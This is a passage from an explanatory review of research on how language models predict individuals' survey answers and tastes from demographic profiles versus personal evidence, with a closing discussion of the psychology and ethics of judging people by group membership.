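Demographic profiles raised alignment in five of the seven models, and all five had homogenization rates above the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models became more accurate by replacing each person with a prototype of their group, and call this "alignment by stereotyping". Conversations lowered the homogenization rate in every model, and in five models it fell below 50 per cent.

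### Stereotyping or a cautious guess?

Guessing the group's median answer gives the smallest average absolute error when a forecaster knows only which group a person belongs to. But a program that always gave the median answers would be at no distance from the centre, so its homogenization rate would be close to 100 per cent, the worst possible score.

Knowing much more about the person barely changes this. Even if a forecaster could explain half of the variance in answers within a group, which is far more than demographics allow, the forecasts would still vary less than people's real answers. Across 55 unrelated questions whose answers follow bell curves, the forecasts would place more than 99 per cent of people nearer to the centre than they are. If the forecaster could explain 80 per cent of the variance, the figure would still be about 96 per cent.

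The human baseline of 50 per cent comes from random draws, which suit a simulated population but not a guess about one person. A rate of 83 per cent is therefore a good reason not to use Qwen2.5 72B for silicon sampling, but it isn't by itself a fault in an assistant making one guess for one user. Judged as forecasts from demographics, the models' answers were, if anything, too far from the centre. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model predicts well either. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate and also the lowest alignment with a profile, and Zhong and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with random noise.

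*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attitudes to retirement saving. Simulated respondents built from demographics alone gave answers closer to the population average than those built from a person's other survey answers. Any careful forecaster would also predict closer to the average when given less information.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the pull towards the centre was related to people's groups. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenization rate each time. In the five models that had become more accurate, the rate with the real labels was higher than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled rates for all six attributes. This shows that the five models used the profiles, because a model that gave everybody the same middling answers would fail the test. But a program that returned each group's true median would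 also pass.

Zhong and colleagues put more weight on Qwen2.5 7B. A profile made this model less accurate, yet it still placed 69 per cent of people nearer to the centre than they were. The researchers take this to rule out the explanation that models move people towards the centre because doing so improves accuracy. The result does show that a model can move people inwards without predicting them any better. However, this model passed the shuffling test for only three of the six attributes, so it may partly have given more middling answers to everyone, which is a different mistake from treating people as typical members of their groups.

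Exaggeration is better evidence of stereotyping, because a good forecaster would get the distance between groups right. When given profiles, five of the seven models placed groups between 3 and 77 per cent further apart than the real groups were. GPT-5.1 slightly understated the distance. None doubled it, and in the earlier example with two equal groups, knowing the group helped until the predicted distance was twice the real one. So a model can exaggerate as much as these did and still predict somewhat better with the profile than without it.

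### What the alignment score rewards

Suppose people typically rate the importance of family at 9 out of 10, new technology at 5 and the acceptability of bribery at 2. One person answers 10, 5 and 1, and another answers 8, 5 and 3. A model that answers 9, 5 and 2 for everybody has a correlation above 0.99 with both of them, even though it can't tell them apart. A high correlation across questions mostly reflects knowing which answers are common to nearly everyone. It can also reflect knowing the length of each scale, since answers on a ten-point scale tend to be higher than those on a four-point scale.

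Qwen2.5 7B scored an alignment of 0.599 with its default answers, which were the same for all 1,000 people. The best any model achieved with a profile was 0.617. Even the default answers are a weak baseline, because a program could instead give everyone the survey's actual average answers.

The largest gains came from the two models with the worst default answers, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B. But adding a profile also changed the task, from answering from the model's own perspective to tailoring the answer to a user. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering as any ordinary person would, rather than as the particular user. Hu and Collier's results for Llama 2 70B raised the same doubt about longer prompts. Zhong and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by giving the models somebody else's profile.

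When a conversation replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell from 81 to 32 per cent, but its alignment also fell, to below the score of its default answers. The same happened in DeepSeek-V3. In the two smallest models, alignment was also lower with a conversation than with no information. These models' answers moved away from the group's centre without moving towards the person. The conversations could hardly have helped, because GPT-5 had invented them from the profiles, and any individual detail it added was not about the real respondent.

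Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. In three of the four models they tested, the answers were significantly further from the group's centre after a real conversation than with a profile. But the test measured only this distance, so it doesn't show whether the answers came closer to what the users thought.

The effect of conversation length varied between models. With career advice, the rate for GPT-5.1 was still 81 per cent after three turns but fell to 24 per cent after five. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 changed more gradually, while that for Qwen2.5 72B stayed above 70 per cent throughout.

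In another small test, GPT-5.1 received the profile along with true statements about each respondent's values, such as a strong attachment to family. Its homogenization rate rose from 81 to 93 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements strengthened the demographic signal, because values and demographics are related. But the rate would also be very high if the model had used the statements well, as it is for the forecaster who explains half the variance. An alignment score for the same test would help to decide between the two explanations.

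### Thirty European countries

A better design measures accuracy for groups and for individuals separately, one question at a time. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, did this with the European Social Survey. Two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. The questions covered topics such as trust in the police, immigration, gay rights and happiness. Each prompt described a respondent in sentences based on up to 20 facts, including country, age, education, income and position on a left-right scale.

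For groups, Wang calculated how well the simulated country averages for each question correlated with the real ones. With Qwen, adding the country's name to age and gender raised the correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. The country's name alone also produced 0.52. With all 20 facts the correlation was only 0.44, and adding political or socioeconomic facts to the short backstory lowered the correlation.

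Wang also gave every respondent a wrong country. The simulated averages matched those of the respondents' real countries less closely than when the backstory named no country, so the name did affect the model's answers. Wang calls the result a country-level assumption, because the country's name leads to one prediction that further facts about the person hardly change. The assumption might come from survey results in the training data or from national stereotypes, and the experiment doesn't show which.

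Wang estimated a country's average more accurately without a language model, by averaging the results from its regional neighbours in the same survey. The median correlation was 0.55, and the typical error was 5.6 per cent of the length of the scale, compared with 18 per cent for Qwen. The neighbours' average was closer to the true level than Qwen's estimate on 41 of the 42 questions. A researcher who had survey results from countries near Poland, but none from Poland itself, would do better to average those results than to ask Qwen to simulate Polish respondents.

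The study also shows how much combining questions can make a model look more accurate. When Wang calculated one correlation across the country averages for all 42 questions, it was 0.82, because scales of different lengths produced high and low averages that the model could easily match. When Wang calculated a separate correlation for each question, the median was 0.44.

### Individual predictions in the same survey

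To test predictions about individuals, Wang compared Qwen's answers with people's real answers within each country, so knowing the country could not improve the match. The correlation averaged about 0.03 and reached only 0.08 in Israel, where it was highest.

People's real answers were more predictable from demographics than that. A regression on age, gender, years of education, household income and left-right position had a median correlation of 0.21 with their answers, after allowing for differences between countries. The five facts therefore explained only about 4 per cent of the variance, which would reduce the typical error by about 2 per cent, and left-right position is itself partly an opinion. But the backstories contained all five facts, and the model's answers explained less than a tenth of a per cent of the variance.

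Part of the problem was randomness in the model's answers. When Wang ran the same simulation twice, 95 per cent of the variation between people within a country was random variation between runs. If that share held for every question, the stable part of the model's answers would correlate at about 0.12 with the real ones (0.027 divided by the square root of 0.05). By this rough calculation, averaging many answers for each person would improve the model's predictions, but the regression would still predict better.

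The answer format also caused errors. Most prompts gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, without saying what the ends meant. On 13 questions the numbers ran in the opposite direction from the wording, and on 10 of these the model ranked countries backwards. For example, the model's answers had a correlation of −0.82 with the real country averages on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

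The same confusion probably explains some of the worst individual predictions. People's feelings about their household income were the easiest answers to predict from demographics, with a correlation of 0.47, but the model's correlation was −0.15. It may well have linked higher income with greater comfort but reversed the scale. In a test with 22 questions, labelling the ends of the scale in words raised the median individual correlation from 0.01 to 0.08. The original survey's respondents saw labelled scales, so the version with bare numbers partly tested whether the model could guess the labels.

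Predicting a country's averages accurately didn't mean predicting its individual people accurately. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages had a correlation with the real ones of 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. The correlations for individuals were much lower, and Switzerland's (0.01) was below Israel's (0.08). A company that tested an assistant on national averages before launching it in Switzerland wouldn't learn how well it predicted individual Swiss users.

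### Would larger models do better?

Wang used the same two models that became less accurate with profiles in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues. Larger models from the same families became more accurate in that experiment, so the European results might reflect only the limits of small models. Wang also notes that models have predicted individuals better when given much richer material about them, such as an interview.

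Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested larger models and added the comparison that the alignment score lacked. They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They mainly compared the models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

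On the American questions, the lookup table predicted 58.9 per cent of answers correctly. Sonnet matched the table when it gave a probability for each option. The small Llama model got about 50 per cent, so size helped, but no model beat the table. A logistic regression on the same demographics got 62.2 per cent, which shows that they contained predictive information the models did not use.

On the World Values Survey, the lookup table matched 38.8 per cent of answers exactly, and the best model, again Sonnet, matched 27.7 per cent. Counting only exact matches exaggerates the gap, because some of the scales have ten points and a near miss counts as wrong. Sonnet's single answers were off by an average of 1.84 scale points, and the table's by 1.74.

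The table had an advantage because it was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions used in the test. An assistant that must guess the stranger's taste in films may have no such data. But when such data were available, none of these four models predicted answers better than simple counting did.

Chen and colleagues also found that demographics explained far too much of the variance in the models' answers. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variance in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. This measure has a similar weakness to the homogenization rate. When a model gives everyone in a group the same best guess, as in the film example, group membership seems to explain all the variance. In a fairer test, the models gave a probability for each option, which allowed them to express uncertainty. Groups then typically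 explained 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variance in the three larger models' answers than in people's, so these models still exaggerated group differences, but by much less than the bank example suggests.

Newer models are harder to judge without such comparisons. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly predicted 40.4 per cent of individual answers from demographic profiles, across 277,500 pairs of a respondent and a question. The test uses SocioBench, a collection of surveys that, as Chen and colleagues point out, doesn't compare models with a simple demographic predictor. A success rate of 40 per cent could be good or bad, depending on how many options the questions have and how evenly people divide between them. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), for example, always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time,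 and a regression on demographics only raised this to 47.0 per cent. The profiles held so little information about people's answers that even an ideal model could hardly have done better than that guess.

Besides predicting too little or too much difference between groups, a model can misuse a profile by placing the differences between the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. It used up to 687 narrow groups defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The comparison covered 164 combinations of model, question and method, four of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

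For each pair of groups, da Silva and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups' answers were, once for people and once for the model. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs, ordered from most to least similar, came out in the same order for the model as for people. The median was 0.06. Some models' answers varied between groups as much as people's did, or more, but rarely between the groups that differed in the survey. In 157 of the 164 combinations, predicting the survey's average distribution of answers for every group was at least as accurate as using the model.

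## Once something is known about the person, does the group still matter?

An assistant that knows only a person's profile predicts that person's opinions little better than one that gives everybody the most common answer. In practice, the stranger from Poland soon turns down a suggestion or mentions a film she loved, and the assistant then has individuating information as well as a demographic prior. Under the weighting formula described earlier, each new piece of evidence should reduce the weight of the prior, but never to zero.

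Facts about a person can predict what they want much better than their group membership does, but group membership may still improve the prediction when added to those facts. Most experiments with language models measure only how much better the facts about the person predict. Psychologists began by studying what group membership adds. They gave people the same facts about members of different groups and compared the resulting judgements.

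### A single incident

Locksley, Borgida and colleagues (1980), in *Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment*, asked students to judge how assertive a person was. Students who knew only the person's sex judged men to be more assertive than women, and irrelevant facts about the person didn't change this. But when students read about one relevant incident, in which the person interrupted a classmate who was dominating a discussion, they judged men and women about equally assertive.

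This departs from what the formula recommends, although it looks admirably fair. In the film example, an assistant that knows only two viewers' ages should predict a 10-point difference in their liking for historical dramas. If both then give one drama the same rating, the predicted difference should shrink to 5 points, and after five identical ratings to 1.7. Students who believed their own stereotype should likewise have kept part of it after a single incident. Perhaps they did, and the difference was too small for the experiment to detect, or they may have treated one incident as much better evidence than it was. In a later paper, Locksley, Hepburn and Ortiz (1982) called such judgements an instance of the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to neglect general frequencies when judging a particular case.

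Krueger and Rothbart (1988), in *Use of Categorical and Individuating Information in Making Inferences About Personality*, asked people to judge how aggressive somebody was, and varied how strongly the person's group and behaviour suggested aggression. The group still had some influence on judgments when people knew of a single aggressive act. That influence disappeared when the person had consistently behaved the same way over time. This is closer to the formula, in which repeated evidence counts for more.

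### When the group changes how evidence is read

In the formula, a rating of 80 counts the same whoever gives it. But real evidence often needs interpretation, and people may use the group to interpret it. In *Stereotypes and the Construal of Individuating Information* (Kunda and Sherman-Williams, 1993), participants read that either a construction worker or a housewife had hit someone who annoyed them. Participants judged the construction worker more aggressive, presumably because they pictured a different kind of blow. When the description made clear what had happened, the person's occupation no longer affected the judgement.

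Ambiguous evidence can therefore make two people seem more different than they would with no evidence. Suppose an older and a younger viewer both describe a historical drama as "quite something". The assistant takes this as praise worth 70 points from the older viewer and as politeness worth 50 from the younger. Averaging these readings with the group means of 60 and 50 gives estimates of 65 and 50. The estimates are now 15 points apart, up from 10 before either viewer wrote anything, because the assistant used age both as its starting point and to decide what the words meant.

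Using the group to interpret evidence is sometimes reasonable, as in the earlier example of shared streaming accounts. But an assistant that explains away every unexpected choice this way will never learn that the stranger likes horror films.

Kunda and Thagard (1996), in *Forming Impressions From Stereotypes, Traits, and Behaviors*, proposed a theory of such effects. They represent the stereotype, the person's behaviour and the possible traits as connected points in a network. Each point strengthens those that fit with it and weakens those that don't, until the network settles into an overall impression. The stereotype can change the meaning of the behaviour, and the behaviour can suppress parts of the stereotype.

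In a review of earlier experiments, participants' judgements had an average correlation of about 0.7 with information about the person and about 0.2 with the stereotype when participants had both. Information about the person therefore explained roughly half of the variance in the judgements, and the stereotype about 4 per cent. When participants knew only the person's group, the stereotype's correlation was about 0.25. The comparison partly reflects the design of the experiments, because researchers chose how extreme to make the behaviour. A participant who reads about a very assertive person and a very passive one has little need of a stereotype. The averages would probably be different if participants had seen only as much evidence as a waiter gets in the first minute with a customer.

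Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg put more weight on effort in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (1990). They proposed that people first place someone in a category and stop there if the available facts seem to fit. If the facts don't fit, they look for a better category, such as "retired translator" instead of "older woman". Only when that fails do they form an impression from the person's attributes one at a time. How far they get depends on how much attention they can spare and whether they have a reason to be accurate. Kunda and Thagard disagreed that the category has to come first, since in their theory people process the group and the behaviour together, but under both theories a waiter who hears an order correctly can still misjudge the customer.

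These experiments mostly concern traits such as assertiveness, which observers must infer from behaviour. Evidence about preferences can be much clearer. When someone says "I can't stand costume dramas", observers have little room to reinterpret the remark to fit a stereotype.

### What employers learn

Economists have looked for the same shift from group to individual in wages. An employer considering a young man for his first job can see his schooling but not how well he will work. In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) reasoned that employers who use schooling to predict his performance should rely on it less as they watch him work.

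They tested the idea with a long-running survey of young Americans that included scores from a military aptitude test. Employers generally didn't see these scores. As the men in the survey gained experience, their wages became less closely related to their schooling and more closely related to their test scores. Employers seemed to be finding out for themselves some of what the test measured.

Altonji and Pierret found little evidence of statistical discrimination in wages by race, so the result for schooling shows that employers revise their first impressions, but not that they do so for every kind of group. Schooling is also partly a record of what a worker has done, and employers may use it openly, while American law forbids them to base pay on race. An employer sees a worker's performance whether or not the first impression was good, but an assistant that never suggests a horror film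 may get no evidence that its first impression was wrong.

### Profiles and earlier opinions on a debate site

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared how much a person's profile and other opinions help a language model predict their views. Their data came from Debate.org, a website where people took sides in debates on topics from euthanasia to chess. They selected 5,775 users with at least five recorded opinions and had nine open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, predict the most recent fifth of each user's opinions. The models were given no information about the user, a profile, the user's earlier opinions, or both. Users had an average of 16 earlier opinions. The researchers removed any that closely resembled an opinion the models had to predict.

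The results are macro F1 scores, which average the model's F1 scores for the two possible answers, "agree" and "disagree". The F1 score for each answer combines how often the model was right when it predicted that answer with how often it predicted that answer for the people who gave it. If users are evenly divided, random guessing scores about 50 and always predicting "agree" scores only 33.

| Subject | No information | Profile | Earlier opinions | Both |
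|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Music | 50.4 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| All subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

A profile by itself raised the overall score by 5.5 points, but it added only 1.3 points for a model that already had the user's earlier opinions. In sports and entertainment, it didn't help and may have slightly lowered the score. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since the music results, for instance, rest on only 144 opinions. Where a drop is real, the models must have used the profile badly, because an ideal forecaster can't do worse with more information.

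Malone and colleagues conclude that opinions about politics and religion are closely tied to social identity, while tastes are more idiosyncratic. This fits the surveys in which countries differed far more on religion than on most other subjects. But the "demographics" in this study included political and religious ideology. One profile described a 23-year-old man as a libertarian and an agnostic, and the model had to predict whether he believed that God is needed to explain the creation of the universe. Agnosticism is itself an opinion, and the answer nearly follows from it. His age and sex would have been much less useful. The study didn't test profiles without the two ideologies, so we can't tell from the 13-point gain for religion how much ordinary demographics contribute. The figures for sports and entertainment are a better guide, because knowing that somebody is a libertarian doesn't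 help much in predicting which team they support.

Earlier opinions didn't help much either. Many were probably irrelevant to the question, such as the same 23-year-old's view on whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers. The models were also small, and most became less accurate when given more than 50 earlier opinions. The best one, Phi-4, reached 63.5 with both kinds of information. No human judges attempted the same task, so it's unclear how much better anyone could do.

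### Two hours with each person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more about each person. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, several economic games and five experiments. A language model then received information about one participant at a time and predicted that participant's answers.

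People don't answer surveys perfectly consistently, so the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. The first version of the study, released in 2024 under the title *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported accuracy relative to this retest:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share of answers the person repeated

If a woman repeats 80 of 100 answers when asked again and the model matches 68 of her original ones, 68 per cent of its predictions are right, but its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Models given interviews averaged 0.85 on this measure on the General Social Survey, while models given only demographic information scored 0.71.

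Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a slightly undecided person has a 90 per cent chance of saying "agree" on any given day and otherwise says "disagree". Her answers on two separate days will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 90 per cent of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). The retest is still useful because it shows that an error rate of 20 per cent can be close to the best anyone could achieve.

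The 2026 version repeats the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 on 150 questions from the survey. The table's last column is accuracy divided by the participants' average consistency of 79.5 per cent.

| Information used | Answers matched | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| None (the most common answer for everybody) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.76 |
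| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The demographic model's score of 0.76 relative to the retest is much less impressive than it looks, because a program that gives everyone the most common answer scores 0.75. Matching people as well as they match themselves would be an improvement of about 20 percentage points over that program. The demographic profile provided 1 of those points, the interview 10, and the interview and survey answers together 13.5.

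Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. It reached 62.2 per cent with demographics alone and 75.2 per cent when it also learned from interviews and surveys. Even after learning how demographics relate to the answers, the demographics-only model did only 3 points better than guessing the most common answer. A demographic profile therefore predicts poorly mostly because it contains little information, and only partly because of how models use it.

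### What kind of evidence helps?

The short self-descriptions in the table helped no more than a profile, even though participants wrote about their own background and personality. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, the rest still gave an accuracy of 67.1 per cent. So information isn't useful just because it is personal. In the experiment by Locksley and colleagues, students who read irrelevant facts also relied on the stereotype.

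The interviews contained more relevant information. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but people volunteer a lot when they tell their life story. In their interviews, people directly stated the answers to about one survey question in ten, and the answers to another four in ten could be inferred. Somebody who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no boss. The interviews were a better guide than survey answers to work, religion, social class and well-being, but survey answers were a better guide to attitudes.

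Another test in the study checked whether the simulations were closer to the person's real answers or to a stereotype. For each participant, the researchers compared the simulation's answers with the person's real ones and with those predicted from age, gender, race, ideology and party alone. Simulations based on short self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic prediction than with the person's real answers, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on both the interview and the survey answers agreed more with the person's real answers, by 3.6 points. This margin is small partly because many people give the answers their demographics suggest.

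Personal evidence didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by an average of 0.27, predictions from interviews and surveys by 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everybody by 0.28. A good prediction of someone's opinions therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction of their choices. The simulated players made choices that were too close to the ones that earned the most money. What people say about themselves may reveal little about how generous they are when it costs them money, or the model may fail to use that information well.

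### Are some groups easier to predict?

An assistant might know everybody's answers to the same questions and still understand some groups better than others. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the groups their model predicted best and worst. In the 2024 version of their paper, the gaps were smaller with interviews than with demographic profiles. The current results are more mixed. For political ideology, the gap was 7.9 percentage points with profiles and 5.2 with interviews and surveys combined. With interviews alone it was 6.9, which is not a statistically significant improvement over profiles. The gap between racial groups grew from 1.8 points with profiles to 3.6 with interviews alone.

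Some gaps exist because groups differ in how consistently they answer. Participants' own retest results also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the combined information may have removed most of the unfairness that a better predictor could remove. That information also reduced the gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap between people who often attend religious services and those who rarely do grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Richer evidence about each person seems to make predictions fairer overall, though a developer would have to check this for each group.

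### Retirement plans

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* tested a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, on people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One version received seven demographic facts about each person, including age, income and marital status. The other received about 175 answers on health, work, money and social life, including the same seven facts. Both predicted an answer the researchers had withheld.

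The additional answers improved some predictions much more than others. The correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28 for how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63, and from 0.31 to 0.49 for satisfaction with life. On an F1 measure weighted by how common each answer was, predictions of how much financial risk people would accept improved only from 0.53 to 0.60, and predictions of whether they thought their memory had changed didn't improve.

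The longer profile also made the predicted populations more realistic. Across 15 questions, an average of 42 per cent of the demographic model's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 28 per cent with the longer profile. That is still a large error for a model given 175 facts about each person. A random forest, a standard statistical method, often predicted individuals better when trained on other people's answers to the same question. Its correlation for working after 63 was 0.44, so the survey contained evidence that the language model failed to use.

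The researchers withheld only the answer they wanted to predict, so the model still had the person's answers to closely related questions. Someone who reports poor health in several ways, for example, has nearly said how she would rate her health overall. The study therefore shows how well a model predicts when it has plenty of evidence on the same subject. An assistant that has just met someone would not have that evidence.

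### What a profile adds to known values

In both studies, the model with more evidence also had, or could work out, much of the person's demographic profile. Neither study removed the demographics to see what they still contributed. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed them for 480 World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries. It uses a language model to rewrite each person's answers as 13 short descriptions, one for each area of values, such as religion, migration or economics. A 14th covers demographics. A model then reads the descriptions and fills in the survey as that person. A prediction counts as correct if it falls in the same range of the scale as the person's real answer.

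The model was right 90.78 per cent of the time with every description available, and 90.54 per cent without demographics. The demographic information was almost completely redundant, which is unsurprising because the other descriptions summarised the answers the model had to give. For example, anyone who knows that the stranger never goes to church doesn't need statistics about churchgoing in Poland.

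In a harder and more informative test, the researchers hid the description of one area at a time and had the model infer those answers from the other 12. Accuracy was 57.4 per cent with demographics and 54.8 per cent without. So group membership still added 2.6 percentage points when the model had a lot of information about the person's values but none directly about the subject. If an assistant has been told the stranger's politics and her views on migration, her age might still help it guess her religious beliefs slightly better.

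Removing the demographic description probably didn't remove all the demographic information. When Wang and colleagues asked the model to infer people's demographics from their values, country was the easiest to infer, and the model got it right for every German respondent. Education and age were much harder, and the model got age right for only 10 per cent of Kenyan respondents. The 2.6 points may therefore understate the contribution of country, which the model could often infer anyway. Even so, how the system presented people's values mattered more than the demographics did. In the harder test, predictions from its written descriptions were 5.3 points more accurate than those from an earlier method that turned each survey answer into a separate statement.

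### Learning individuals by accident

Training on personal evidence can also give the false impression that a model has learned about groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how particular people would judge texts, using their demographic attributes. The task resembles Hu and Collier's, in which persona prompts gave models without this training little help. Training made the models more accurate, but across five tasks, most of the gain came from learning how particular annotators behaved. The models learned little about how judgements relate to demographics.

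A detailed profile can identify a single person in a dataset. If the dataset contains only one 68-year-old woman with a doctorate, a model may learn that the person with this profile rates most comments as harmless. It will then predict her other ratings well, and it will seem to have learned how older, highly educated women rate comments. But it will also predict the first woman's opinions for any other woman with the same profile.

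To find out whether a model has learned about a group, researchers have to test it on people whose answers were not in its training data. Park and colleagues tested their trained models this way, which may help explain why demographic information improved predictions so little in their study. The difference between learning about a group and learning about individuals in it matters less for an assistant with a regular user, because an assistant that has learned the user's habits can predict her tastes without knowing anything about her group.

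## Can an accurate inference from group membership still wrong someone?

An assistant can suggest a Polish restaurant to the stranger without making any of the four errors described at the start. Several philosophers think an inference this careful can still wrong a person, though they disagree about what the wrong is. Others think nobody wrongs a person just by using good evidence about her group.

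### The case for using group evidence

Many people believe that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual, not as a member of a group. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Beeghly quotes in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, thinks this belief "may not even be plausible". He argues that assessments that seem individual are generalisations too. An employer who trusts a glowing reference, for example, relies on the fact that people with such references usually work well. Aigner and Cain made the same point about test scores.

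Blum, who criticises stereotyping on other grounds, agrees with much of this in *Racial Discrimination and Color Blindness* (2002). In his view, a college that selects students by grades, test scores and recommendations doesn't treat them as individuals any more than a college that also considers race. He thinks the fact that students work for their grades but are born into a race has nothing to do with individuality, because race, sex and origins are just as central to most people's sense of who they are as their achievements.

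Ignoring what one knows about a group can also make beliefs less accurate. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* describes a class exercise about Steve, a man whose personality sketch fits librarians better than farmers. The teacher explained that even if the sketch fits librarians 20 times as often, Steve is still more than twice as likely to be a farmer. This is correct if there are more than 40 male farmers for every male librarian, because 40 divided by 20 is 2. A student asked whether this was reasoning from a gender stereotype, and therefore wrong. But someone who refused to consider how few men are librarians would usually guess the wrong job.

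The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses a case in which accuracy and decency seem to conflict. The night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the Black historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club. A woman handed him her coat-check ticket and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few of its members were, so the odds may well have favoured her guess that he was an attendant. Ignoring those odds would have meant disregarding evidence about who worked there, but by following them she treated the host of a party as a servant.

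In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger considers three explanations of what the woman did wrong. She may have been right to believe that Franklin was an attendant and wrong only to act on it. The belief itself may have been immoral. Bolinger favors the third explanation, that the belief was irrational even though the odds supported it.

### Versions of the claim to be treated as an individual

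In 1965, the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told employees not to serve a group of rowdy young customers, and the employees took this to mean anyone who looked queer. A gay-rights group called the Janus Society protested that people should be judged by their worth and behaviour, not their appearance. Beeghly observes that this complaint would still be valid even if queer customers really had been rowdier than others on average.

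Beeghly thinks it is absurd to say that judging people by their group is always wrong, because that principle would forbid ordinary, harmless inferences. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket assumes that someone in a uniform is an employee who will help her. Someone looking at a 1966 photograph of Barbara Gittings picketing for gay rights correctly guesses that she was a lesbian, which Gittings wanted people to know. Neither guess seems to wrong anybody.

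A defender could say that we wrong people only when we see them merely as examples of a type and aren't ready to change our minds. On this view, the child does nothing wrong if she is open to learning more about the person in the uniform. But the staff at Dewey's would also have done nothing wrong if they would have warmed to their queer customers on meeting them elsewhere. Beeghly thinks that the staff would still have wronged the people they took for troublemakers.

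Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead proposes that you treat someone as an individual if your treatment of her takes account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, including statistics. The child passes this test because the uniform is the only relevant information she has. An assistant fails it if it keeps suggesting pierogi to someone who has ordered Sichuan food four Fridays in a row.

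Beeghly objects that the rule doesn't explain why people in particular deserve such care. A woman who picks a cup from her cupboard without considering everything she knows about it fails, in the same sense, to treat the cup as an individual, but she does nothing wrong. The rule can also excuse prejudice when information is hard to get. Beeghly imagines a man from a closed sect who sees queer protesters from a bus and silently condemns them as degenerates. He can't get off to talk to them, and his sect has kept other information from him, so he may have used all the information he could reasonably get, but Beeghly thinks he still wrongs them.

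*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) bases the requirement to treat people this way on respect for autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. It doesn't ask anyone to stop generalising. In a later version, which Beeghly quotes, Eidelson sets two conditions. We must give reasonable weight to any available and relevant evidence of how a person has shaped her life, and if we make judgements about her choices, we must not disparage her capacity to make them.

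To illustrate the condition about choices, Beeghly gives the example of people who expect a woman at a party to pick up a baby. If they expect this because women often love babies, they allow that she may choose not to. But if they believe that biology forces women to love babies, they disparage her capacity to choose, even if she does pick the baby up.

Eidelson's account explains why we owe people more than we owe cups. It also fits preferences, because tastes and opinions often come from things people have chosen to do. If the stranger spent her career translating Chinese and came to love Sichuan food, an assistant that knows this and still predicts her tastes from her age disregards part of what she has made of her life. But the man on the bus is still a problem for the account, because he can meet both conditions while despising the protesters. He has no access to their life stories,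 and he may believe that they freely chose to live as they do.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and Eidelson thinks it is wrong when it is harmful or disrespectful. Neither claims that all wrongful discrimination is a failure to treat people as individuals. Beeghly concludes that the complaint "you didn't treat me as an individual" can sometimes be justified, but that its force always depends on a deeper objection such as disrespect.

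### Agency and exceptions

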